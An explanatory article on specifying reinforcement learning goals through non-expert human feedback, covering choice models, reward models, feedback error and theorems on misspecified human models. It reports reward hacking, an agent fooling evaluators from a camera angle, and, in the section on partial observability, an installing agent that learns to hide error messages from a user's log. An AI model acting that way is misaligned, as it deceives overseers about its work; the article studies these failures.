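# Specifying goals for reinforcement learning agents through non-expert human feedback

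## How human feedback becomes an agent's goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and it usually also receives a number, the reward. The rewards fully define the agent's goal, and an engineer normally writes the rule that produces them. People with no training in machine learning (non-experts) can instead convey the goal by comparing short videos of the agent at work, pressing a button when it does well, demonstrating the task, correcting a mistake or filling in a form. Software then infers from these signals what the agent should pursue.

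Attempts to turn human feedback into an agent's goal go back at least to 2001. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) lists among the first a software agent named Cobot, whose reward function many users built together. In 2011, two research groups independently began to infer goals from preferences between behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks in experiments on video games and simulated robots. Most researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most of the public knows it, if at all, from chatbot training.

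### The agent, its policy and its reward

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a household robot as a running example. The robot arrives in a new home already able to move and grasp, and has to learn where this family keeps things, which tools to use and what to leave alone. Its observations are camera images and sensor readings. Its actions may be small, such as turning a joint, or large, such as carrying a cup to the cupboard. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A reward function gives a number to each state or action, such as 1 for every cup placed in the cupboard and −5 for every cup broken. The return is the sum of those numbers over a stretch of behaviour, so an afternoon with three cups put away and one broken has a return of −2. Training adjusts the policy to make the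 expected return as high as possible.

Even that simple reward function is a bad one. A robot that leaves the cups on the table all afternoon gets a return of 0, which is higher than the return of the robot that tidied three and broke one. A robot that takes the same cup out of the cupboard and puts it back a hundred times gets a return of 100. The designer can fix both problems but will then have to look for others.

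Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that in a toy maze, the designer can simply subtract one point per step and add one for reaching the exit. In a complex application, the designer has to foresee every obstacle and also decide, in numbers, how much of one goal to give up for another. They describe an agent in a boat race that learned to hit special targets along the track, which earned points, instead of heading for the finish. This is called reward hacking. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that rewarding only final success does not solve the problem, because such a rare signal gives the agent little to learn from, so designers add intermediate rewards, which tend to reward things that merely accompany success.

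A robot that cleans tables needs a reward function computed from its own sensors, and Christiano and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to write one. The robot's owner, however, can tell at a glance whether a table is clean. Learning from human feedback relies on people's ability to recognise a result that they don't know how to specify.

### Intention, interface and signal

The route from what a person wants to what the agent does has six stages, and something can go wrong at each: the person's intention, the interface, the signal, the choice model, the reward model and the trained policy.

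*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018) starts with a person who has an intention for the task and conveys it through demonstrations recorded before training and comparisons made during it. This assumes that the intention exists before the person gives feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research indicating that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them, so their answers depend partly on how they are asked. A person comparing clips may therefore end up with firm preferences they didn't have at the start. For matters of taste, Metz and colleagues allow that a true reward function might not exist.

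The **interface** is everything the person sees and can do when giving feedback. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues saw two clips of one to two seconds each and had four possible answers: left, right, tie, or can't tell. They also had a page of instructions to pick the clip in which better things happened and to judge only what they actually saw, with a definition of "better" for each task. For a one-legged hopping robot, the first priority was that its centre should move to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. These non-experts were passing on a goal that the researchers had already put into words, which is easier than conveying a goal of their own to a machine.

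People can't judge what the interface doesn't show them. The standard reward for those simulated robots included a penalty for large torques at the joints, but torque isn't visible in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty. In other tasks, the hidden quantity matters. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which people judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images. They couldn't tell whether the hand was moving towards the object or only into their line of sight to it, and the agent learned to do the latter. The list of answers can also distort the feedback. If it lacks the answer a person has in mind, they pick the nearest one, and the software treats that as their real opinion.

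**Signal.** The signal is what the person does: the click, the score, the demonstration. Its form is the feedback type.

| Feedback type | What the person sees | What the person does | With the household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two or more clips or results | Picks the better one or ranks them, sometimes with "tie" or "can't tell" as options | Prefers the clip in which the cushions end up on the sofa |
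| Evaluative feedback | One stretch of behaviour, live or recorded | Presses good or bad, or gives a score | Gives today's cleaning 3 out of 5 |
| Demonstration | The task, with no behaviour of the agent to judge | Performs the task, or steers the robot through it | Loads the dishwasher while the robot records |
| Correction | The agent's behaviour, as it happens or afterwards | Takes over, pushes the arm onto another path, or supplies an improved version | Turns the robot's wrist so that the glass stays upright |
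| Advice in words | The agent's behaviour or situation | Says or types what to do, or what was wrong | Tells it to carry the wet mop around the carpet |
| Written goal | A form, a list of features or a set of candidate goals, sometimes with examples of behaviour | States rules, sets weights or chooses a candidate | Enters the rule that the remote control belongs on the armrest |

People also give feedback unintentionally, such as by grimacing or pressing an emergency stop. Kaufmann and colleagues regard emergency stops only as a supplement to other feedback, because they are rare and mainly show what the agent should avoid.

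More informative types of feedback generally take more effort to give. A comparison is quick and requires no skill at the task, but one answer conveys little. A demonstration conveys much more, but only if the person can do the task, and even capable people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A score can show how much better one result is than another, but the person has to score consistently from one clip to the next. A correction takes effort and depends on the person's skill.

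Human feedback contains errors because people get tired, misread a clip or press the wrong key, and annotators paid per label have an incentive to rush. When people give feedback by pressing a button while the agent acts, the press always comes after the action that prompted it, so the software has to infer whether it refers to the last movement, an earlier one or the whole sequence.

### The choice model

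To get from clicks to a reward function the software needs a choice model, a formula that states how likely a person is to give each possible answer if a given reward function is what they want. The software then searches for the reward function under which the collected answers are most likely. Researchers have a general formula of this sort that covers all the feedback types. For comparisons the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, published by two statisticians in 1952. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ as the returns of two clips, the probability that the person picks clip 1 is

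$$P(\text{clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Suppose the robot clears the whole table in one clip, for a return of 2, and half of it in the other, for a return of 1. The probability that the owner chooses the better clip is then $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or 73%. Equal returns give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

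The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' returns. Returns of 102 and 101 also give a 73% chance that the first clip is preferred, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward, and the researchers had to set it by convention.

Taken literally, the formula makes mistakes on easy questions almost impossible. At a difference of 10 the owner would pick the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons, and real people press the wrong key more often than that however obvious the question is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, with each clip equally likely:

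$$P' = 0.9 \times P + 0.1 \times 0.5$$

For returns of 2 and 1, $P'$ is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 71%. Since $P$ can't exceed 1, $P'$ can't exceed 0.95, however much better one clip is than the other.

The cap limits how much a single mistaken answer can affect the reward function. When the software fits the reward function, it gives each answer a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to that answer. The cap keeps this penalty to no more than 3. Without the cap, one misclick at a difference of 10 would add a penalty of 10, about as much as fourteen answers to which the formula assigned 50%, and the software would change the reward function a lot to reduce it.

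Some inconsistency in people's answers is useful. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that an owner who always chose the better clip would reveal only the order of the clips, whereas the rate at which an inconsistent owner chooses it, such as 73% or 95%, also shows how far apart they are. But this inference holds only if the mistakes follow the formula. An attentive owner with a slight preference and a tired owner with a strong one may both choose the better clip 73% of the time. The usual remedy is to multiply the difference in return by a coefficient that is high for reliable people and low for careless ones. This coefficient is hard to estimate because the available method requires test questions whose right answers the researchers already know.

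The formula can also misdescribe how people judge a clip. It gives equal weight to reward at every moment of the two seconds, but psychologists find that the beginning and end of an experience disproportionately affect how people judge it. If the owner judges mostly by the last half-second, the software will still spread the credit across the whole clip.

### The reward model and the trained policy

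This fitting produces a reward function, usually a neural network, called the reward model. It is needed because people only have time to judge a small part of what the agent does (under 1% in the 2017 experiments). The reward model scores all of it, including behaviour nobody has looked at.

A reward model has to generalise beyond the answers it was trained on, and many reward functions fit those answers. Suppose the agent's owner labels clips only in the evening, and the kitchen lamp happens to be on in every clip with a clean table. A reward function based on clean tables and one based on lamplight would predict her answers equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues call this causal confusion, and note that models fitted to comparisons are prone to it because each label carries so little information.

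The agent then trains on the reward model as it would on a hand-written reward function. Training searches for behaviour that scores highly, so it can find behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. The robot may end up switching on the lamp, for example. Casper and colleagues distinguish this from a failure that can occur even when every reward during training was correct. If all the dirty cups in training were in the kitchen, "go to the kitchen" and "fetch the dirty cups" earned the same rewards, and the policy may have learned the wrong goal.

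In practice the stages form a loop. While the agent trains, the software cuts clips from its latest behaviour, sends them to the owner and refits the reward model, so the owner can see what the agent is doing with the lamp and vote against it. But if the reward model undervalues a behaviour, the agent gradually stops doing it, and the owner can't vote for it because it no longer appears in the clips.

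### Error, inconsistency and disagreement

How much harm a bad answer does to the learned goal depends on where it came from.

A random error does not depend on what the person is judging, as when the owner means to press left but presses right. If she presses the wrong button on a quarter of all comparisons, a single label is wrong 25% of the time. The majority of five labels on the same pair is wrong only about 10% of the time, and more labels bring the error rate close to zero.

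Collecting more labels does not remove systematic error, which depends on features of the thing judged. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its value. A could be wiping the table, and B cleaning behind the cooker, where people seldom look. The evaluators value B at 4 on average, but A wins 60% of direct comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives A a higher reward than B, by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. More comparisons would only make the estimate of this difference more precise.

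Feedback is inconsistent when a person gives different answers to the same question or an equivalent one. For example, the owner might prefer the first clip on Monday and the second on Friday when shown the same pair. The cause could be random error, fatigue, a change of mind, a different wording of the question or the clips she saw just before. Researchers can observe inconsistency without knowing its cause. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since an owner who never looks behind the cooker gives the same wrong answer every time.

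People may also want different things. One partner wants the books arranged by author and the other by colour, and neither is mistaken. The standard method fits one reward function to both and treats their differences as noise, so the majority wins, according to Casper and colleagues. They report that in early work on language models, rates of agreement among annotators, and between annotators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%.

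An agreement rate like that doesn't tell us how much of the disagreement is error. If everyone wants the same thing and each person errs at random with probability $p$, two people agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The formula is the same if nobody errs but a share $p$ of a large group wants the opposite. In both cases, 63% agreement corresponds to a $p$ of about one quarter. Collecting more labels per clip helps average out random errors, but if a quarter of people want the opposite, it only makes it more certain that they are outvoted.

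### Two senses of reliability

Non-experts can reliably give an agent its goal if the learned goal is both repeatable and faithful. A goal is repeatable if the agent would end up pursuing it again after the same people, or others like them, gave fresh feedback and the software ran once more. It is faithful if it is the goal the person intended. Testing either property requires comparing how the reward functions rank behaviour, or what the resulting policies do, because many reward functions with different values lead to the same best behaviour.

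The goal in the cooker example is repeatable but unfaithful, since every new batch of labels ranks table-wiping highest. A reward model fitted to thirty careful labels may be faithful on one run and far off on the next.

Metz and colleagues make a similar distinction for the feedback itself. They call feedback precise if it stays the same over repeated measurement, and unbiased if it has little systematic error. Feedback with both properties helps the agent learn the right goal but does not guarantee it, because the learned goal also depends on a choice model that may misdescribe the person and a reward model that may generalise badly.

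Repeatability is easier to test than faithfulness, because researchers can collect the labels again, retrain and compare the results without knowing the right goal. Testing faithfulness requires a known goal. Experimenters usually supply one by telling people what goal to judge by, as the instructions for the hopping robot did, and then score the agent with a reward function hidden from it. When people have their own goal, there is no such score, and the remaining test is to ask them whether they like the result. Casper and colleagues warn that this test relies on the same human approval used to train the reward model, so people are likely to repeat their labelling mistakes when they judge the finished agent.

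## What theory says about recovering a goal from imperfect feedback

### Every signal as a choice

The Bradley-Terry formula applies only when a person chooses between two clips. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extended it to demonstrations, corrections, stop buttons and advice by treating whatever a person does as a choice among the things she could have done. They call this reward-rational choice.

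To apply it, a researcher has to supply two things. One is the choice set $C$, the list of options the person had. The other is a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a path through the kitchen but not a sentence or a push. In the simplest version each option stands for a single stretch of behaviour, and the person picks option $c$ with probability

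$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta R(\psi(c')))}$$

where $R$ is the return of that behaviour and $\beta$ is a number that describes how reliably the person picks the better option. With two clips and $\beta = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Signal | What the person could have done | The behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either of the two clips | What the robot does in that clip |
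| Demonstration | Perform the task in any possible way | The performance itself |
| Correction | Push the arm by any amount in any direction | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Pressing stop | Press the button or leave it alone | For a press, the behaviour so far and then standing still; for no press, whatever the robot was about to do |

Suppose the household robot is carrying a full bucket across the carpet. Continuing would bring a return of −2, and standing still a return of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the owner presses stop with a probability of 88%. If she presses it, the software lowers its estimate of the return from continuing, so the robot can avoid the same mistake in future. If she doesn't, that is evidence that the return is higher.

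The same method gives a less literal reading of other signals. People tend to press "bad" when a robot does worse than they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat a "bad" as standing for the behaviour the person expected. Software can also interpret an instruction by considering what else the person might have said. A robot told to carry a wet mop around the carpet could comply by staying still, but the software can infer that its owner wants it to move, because otherwise she would have told it to stay put.

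Researchers know the choice set for certain only when the feedback is a comparison. For the other signals they have to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. For example, an owner who can't reach the top shelf will put the cups on a lower one. If the researcher assumes that she could have used any shelf, the software will infer that she prefers the cups there. Researchers don't always agree on the set. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) models a stop button as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have pressed it, so a press after seven seconds is also evidence that the person preferred stopping then to stopping after six or eight.

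The same formula assigns a probability to every signal, so the software can multiply the probabilities of a demonstration, a correction and some comparisons, and look for the reward function that makes them all together most likely.

At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the best option more reliably. For two clips with returns of 2 and 1, she picks the better one 62% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 95% at $\beta = 3$. People who choose this way are called "Boltzmann-rational", and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper of May 2026, still describes this as the most common model of human feedback. A low $\beta$ can come from carelessness, but also from a task that is hard to demonstrate or a clip that is hard to read.

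Many researchers leave $\beta$ at 1. Ghosal and colleagues show that overestimating it is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the owner slips and picks the worse of two clips whose rewards differ by 1. If the software assumes $\beta = 1$, that answer has a 27% probability under her true reward function, which is unremarkable. If it assumes $\beta = 5$, the probability is 0.7%, and a single slip counts heavily against the true goal. Software that assumes too low a value learns more slowly but keeps more candidate goals under consideration.

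### What random error costs

Suppose the owner reverses her answer by accident at a rate $e$, whatever the clips show. If she would otherwise pick clip 1 with probability $P$, she now picks it with probability

$$(1-e)P + e(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(P-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, this exceeds 50% exactly when $P$ does, so accidents shrink the better clip's lead but don't reverse it.

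To see what this costs in labels, take a pair on which she has a firm preference, and count +1 for each correct label and −1 for each wrong one. Each label adds $1-2e$ on average, so the expected total after $n$ labels is $n(1-2e)$. Chance moves the total up or down by an amount that grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. For the total to stay clear of zero, $n(1-2e)$ has to exceed some multiple of $\sqrt{n}$, which means that $n$ has to grow roughly as

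$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

At $e = 0.3$ this is 1/0.16, or 6.25 times the value for error-free labels. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound in probability theory, shows that the chance of a wrong majority among $n$ labels is at most $\exp(-n(1-2e)^2/2)$. At $e = 0.3$, 58 labels are therefore enough to bring that chance below 1%. About 230 are enough at $e = 0.4$, and about 920 at $e = 0.45$. In practice nobody labels one pair 58 times, but the reward model pools labels from many similar pairs, which has much the same effect as repeated labels.

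Random error does distort the estimated differences between outcomes. With $e = 0.3$ the owner picks the better clip at most 70% of the time, so software that doesn't allow for accidents will fit a difference of at most ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to any single pair. A scratched table and a flooded kitchen could then both be scored about 0.85 worse than a tidy room. The order is right, but a robot that has to weigh a small risk of a flood against a steady gain in tidiness also needs the sizes of the differences. Adding accidents to the choice model, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming that 10% of answers were random, corrects this if the assumed rate is about right.

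If the error rate is higher for dark or crowded clips, for example, the error is partly systematic, and the majority is wrong wherever the rate exceeds one half.

### A harmful feature the owner cannot see

Suppose now that the owner always gives the feedback she intends but lacks some information. The robot can wipe the table with soap or with a strong cleaning fluid. The soap leaves a modest shine, for a return of 1. The fluid leaves a better shine, worth 2, but also slowly dissolves the varnish. The owner would value that damage at −5 if she knew about it, so the fluid's true return is −3. The clips show the shine but not the damage.

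With $\beta = 1$ she picks the fluid 73% of the time. Her error rate on this pair, measured against what she wants, is also 73%, so $1-2e$ is negative and more labels make a wrong majority more likely. If the software weighs two candidate goals, one where the fluid is better by 1 and one where the soap is, each label for the fluid multiplies the odds on the first goal by 2.7, and each label for the soap divides them by 2.7. The odds in favour of the fluid are about 100 to 1 after ten typical labels and about ten billion to 1 after fifty.

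More careful labelling makes this worse, since an owner with $\beta = 3$ picks the fluid 95% of the time. The problem also wouldn't show up in an average error rate. If only one pair in fifty involves the fluid, about 1.5% of all labels are wrong for this reason, far fewer than ordinary slips would produce. Yet the trained robot will use the fluid on every table, because the reward model scores it highest.

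### Learning how good the behaviour looks

This can't happen when the person giving feedback sees everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier proof that unlimited comparisons from such a person, if she is Boltzmann-rational, determine the return of every possible stretch of behaviour, up to one added constant. The proof inverts the Boltzmann formula to calculate the difference between two clips' returns from how often she prefers one to the other. The unknown constant doesn't affect rankings, so the comparisons also determine which policy is best.

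Lang and colleagues then consider a person who sees only part of what happened. She forms a belief about the rest and judges each clip by the return she expects under that belief. If the software still treats her judgments as if she saw everything, it learns how good the behaviour looks to her instead of its actual return, and training produces the policy that looks best to her.

They define two ways in which such a policy can go wrong compared with the truly best policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy leads the person to overestimate its return by more, and so looks better to her. In *overjustification*, it leads her to underestimate its return by less, but its true return is lower. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the person sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of the two when compared with a best policy that doesn't look best. Deceptive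 inflation, as defined, doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

Their examples involve an agent that installs software while the user reads a log. In one, the agent can run an installation normally, skip it, or run it with error messages switched off. If the installation doesn't appear in the log, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. A user who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate a log with no entry above one with an error message, so the agent learns to hide errors. In the other, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent asks for a detailed report, which the user would prefer not to read. If she suspects that a missing entry means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to fill the log with detail to show that the installation succeeded. In simulations of the first example, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing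 normally at exactly the level of user suspicion that the theory predicted.

The obvious remedy is to include the person's limited view in the choice model. Lang and colleagues analyze how much this can help, assuming the software knows exactly what she believes after each observation. They find that it helps, but when two outcomes look the same to her, her answers depend only on their average return, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. Suppose a clean log could mean either a proper installation or one with hidden errors, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Returns of 4 for the proper installation and 0 for the one with hidden errors average 2, as do returns of 0 and 4, or −100 and 104. She would answer every possible question the same way under all three, so no number of labels can distinguish them, and an agent that adopts the last will go out of its way to hide errors.

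In other settings, such as the example with the detailed log, the structure of the task removes the ambiguity, because the same states appear in many different sequences and each state must have the same reward wherever it appears. Lang and colleagues also prove that in these settings a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. As a proof of concept, they trained agents on the answers of a simulated user in four settings. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while RLHF with the correct beliefs found it in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck.

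It is a strong assumption that the software knows what people believe. People's beliefs differ, and Lang and colleagues concede that in a complex environment people don't form a belief about every detail. They suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them. Another option is to combine many cheap labels with a few expensive ones from people who can see everything. For the varnish, someone could closely inspect a few tables a month later.

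### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the goal

To correct for what the owner overlooks, the software needs a model of how she gets from what she wants to what she does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that it can't learn this model from the same data as the goal, however long it observes her.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The software has access only to the resulting behaviour. Even if it can predict that behaviour perfectly, as they assume, some planner would produce the same behaviour from any given reward function. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

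An owner who mops the kitchen every evening may want a clean floor and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead want a dirty floor and systematically do the opposite of what would get her one, or she may want nothing and mop by reflex. All three accounts predict her behaviour equally well in every situation the software could ever observe. Whatever policy a robot picks without knowing which account is true, there is a reward function compatible with the evidence under which it loses at least half as much as it could possibly lose.

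A scientist would normally prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the account, and find that this doesn't help. The account in which the owner wants the reverse and does the reverse of what she wants is only two minus signs longer than the one in which she is sensible. The reflex account is little longer than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account, with her actual goals, her blind spots and her bad planning, is longer. They admit that the result depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could make the realistic account the shortest, and that they can only argue for it in "reasonable" languages.

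The same problem is easier to see in comparison data. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in return. The person picks the first clip 88% of the time whether the difference is 2 at $\beta = 1$, 1 at $\beta = 2$ or −2 at $\beta = -1$. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out the last case, in which the person always aims for the worse clip. Armstrong and Mindermann call this requirement a normative assumption, meaning that it determines how the software interprets the data and can't be learned from the data.

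In practice, the most absurd interpretations of feedback do little harm, because nobody seriously doubts that a person told to pick the better clip is trying to do so. Plausible interpretations are more of a problem. If an owner never rewards cleaning behind the cooker, she may have overlooked it or she may not care, and her labels are the same in both cases. Researchers can settle some of these questions by giving people a known goal and studying their mistakes, but this assumes that people make the same mistakes with an assigned goal as with their own.

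### How wrong the model of the person can be

Any choice model will be partly wrong, so in practice it matters how much error the model can have before the inferred goal is wrong too. The main theorems on this concern inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour such as demonstrations.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the common models tolerate, given unlimited data. Software that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and only has to find the best policy will succeed with anyone who takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, even if their mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. This resembles the result for random error, where the majority answer is still correct. If the same software has to rank all policies correctly, it tolerates only a wrong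 value of $\beta$. Software that assumes a perfect demonstrator tolerates no error.

None of the usual models is robust to a mistake about what the person believes her actions will do, or about her discount rate, which is how much less a reward is worth to her for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that even a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022.

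The reason is that very different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Choose any number $\Phi$ for each state of the house, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by adding

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. For someone who plans with that $\gamma$, the additions cancel out along any path, apart from a constant that depends on the starting point, so her behaviour stays the same. For someone who plans with a different rate $\gamma'$ they don't cancel, and $(\gamma-\gamma')\Phi(s')$ is left over at every step. If the owner's rate is 0.99, the software assumes 0.98, and $\Phi$ is 1,000 when the robot is next to the sofa, then 10 points are left over for every step that ends there. That could outweigh everything else. Two owners whose goals differ in this way behave identically, but by the software's reckoning they want completely different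 things.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the inferred and true reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1. They can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they regard as very large, however small the error in the discount rate. When there are small errors in the observed behaviour, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function can guarantee a distance below 1.

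This last result is less alarming than it sounds. An owner who very slightly prefers clean floors behaves almost exactly like one who very slightly prefers dirty floors, so a tiny change in what the software observes can reverse the inferred goal. On the scale, this is a maximal error regardless of how strongly the owner cares, but an owner who hardly cares loses very little. She loses a lot only if she cares very much and her behaviour looks almost random for a reason other than indifference, such as a controller she can't work.

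Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too have a negative theorem. When actions vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations they can construct a person who deviates from the assumed model by as little as they like in every situation, but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong. To do this they have to give the person a peculiar bias towards exactly the actions in the data, as if the owner had a special liking for pouring 203.7 millilitres of water and had happened to do so while the robot was recording. They consider such people unlikely and prove a second theorem that rules them out:

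$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred weights $\tilde\theta$ of the reward function and the true ones $\theta^*$, such as the reward for a clean floor and the penalty for a broken cup. The right side has the average gap between how the person acts, $\pi^*$, and how the model assumes she acts, $\tilde\pi$. This gap is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Halving it halves the bound on the squared distance, so the bound on the distance itself falls by a factor of about 1.4.

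The theorem requires the probability of each action to be *strongly log-concave* in the weights, with $c$ measuring how strongly. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for an option should never make a person who already prefers it switch to something else. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition, but report that many natural biases satisfy it. They also tested the conclusion in small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated biases and one derived from real people's demonstrations. In these tests, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

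Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems seldom have. They also argue that the distance between weights can be small even when two goals are opposed, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds.

The two sets of theorems are compatible, as the sofa example shows. If changing the weights in some direction has no effect on behaviour, the probability of the observed actions is constant in that direction, so $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues' condition therefore excludes exactly the pairs of goals that the theorem on discounting relies on. A reward function with five weights on features that an engineer picked in advance can plausibly satisfy this condition, but there is much less reason to expect a neural network that scores raw video to do so. Skalse and Abate agree that narrowing the set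 of possible goals could avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the narrower set must still contain the true goal.

Their theorems also assume that the software observes whole policies, as it would from plentiful demonstrations. Discounting has little effect when people compare two-second clips, though a person may still judge a clip by what it seems likely to lead to, which regret-based choice models are designed to capture.

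A correct model of a person's biases can do more than prevent damage. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, describes simulations in which some biases made the reward easier to infer, provided that the software knew which bias the person had. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the finding, this can work better than learning from a perfect demonstrator. Perfect behaviour can hide how much more someone values one option than another. For example, a perfectly patient owner always goes for the more valuable of two chores, however far away it is, so her choice reveals only which one is more valuable. For an impatient owner, suppose a chore loses half its value with each extra metre. If she picks the more valuable chore when it is 2 metres farther away than the other, but not when it is 3 metres farther, it must be worth between four and eight times as much.

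Software that assumes the impatient owner is patient will get this wrong. In a grid world from the same paper, a person who can see only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't see a larger one farther off. Software that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward must be nearly as good. Across randomly generated environments and a simulated driving task, *Human irrationality* reports that assuming the wrong model did far more harm than the biases did. The researchers knew the bias in these simulations because they had programmed it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that with real people, that knowledge has to come from a source other than the demonstrations.

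### Pooling people who want different things

All of these results concern one person with one goal. Annotation projects usually combine many people's answers without recording what each person wants. According to Lang and colleagues, Siththaranjan and co-authors (2023) analyse what RLHF does when the algorithm lacks this kind of information, such as who gave which answer.

Suppose a hundred households have to settle on one setting for their robots, either vacuuming in the evening (option A) or waiting until morning (option B). Sixty households mildly prefer the evening and value A at 1 and B at 0. The other forty have a baby who is asleep by then, and they value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone answers according to their own preference without mistakes, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it higher, even though the average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. Unlike in the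 cooker example, which also produced a 60 to 40 split, the evaluators here have not overlooked anything.

Mistakes would help. With $\beta = 1$, the sixty households, who don't care much, pick A only 73% of the time, while the other forty almost always pick B. A's share falls to 44% and B wins. A wins again when $\beta$ is above about 1.6. If a project asks each household five times and keeps only its majority answer, each household's recorded answer becomes more accurate, but the inconsistency that showed how little the sixty cared is lost. This can change the learned goal from B to A, which makes the pooled goal worse.

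However, inconsistency can't be relied on to convey strength of preference, because error-free answers contain none. If sixty of a hundred households valued A at 10 and forty valued B at 1, their error-free answers would be exactly the same as those in the example, but A would be better on average, at 6 against 0.4. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), which treats preference learning as a form of voting, states the general result that comparisons can't identify exactly which option has the highest average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) links the problem of ranking options by average reward from pairwise data to a robust version of Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about voting.

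Even when an algorithm cannot find the best option, it might still find a reasonably good one. *Distortion* measures how good, as the factor by which the best available average reward exceeds what the algorithm achieves in the worst case, once everybody's rewards are on the same scale. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a lower bound on distortion for any voting rule when each person contributes one comparison. The proof uses populations whose comparisons end in a tie. For instance, suppose 32% of people value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 68% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1, with $\beta = 10$. A then wins half of its comparisons against any other option, although its average reward is 0.32 and each of the others averages 0.07. If there are many options and they all tie, an algorithm has no reason to pick A and will usually get less than a quarter of the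 best available average reward.

The limit is roughly $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large, so more consistent annotators make the worst case worse, as in the vacuum cleaner example. The limit also holds when people answer more than one question, as long as the voting rule rarely picks an option that loses to every other option by majority. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, an existing method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons.

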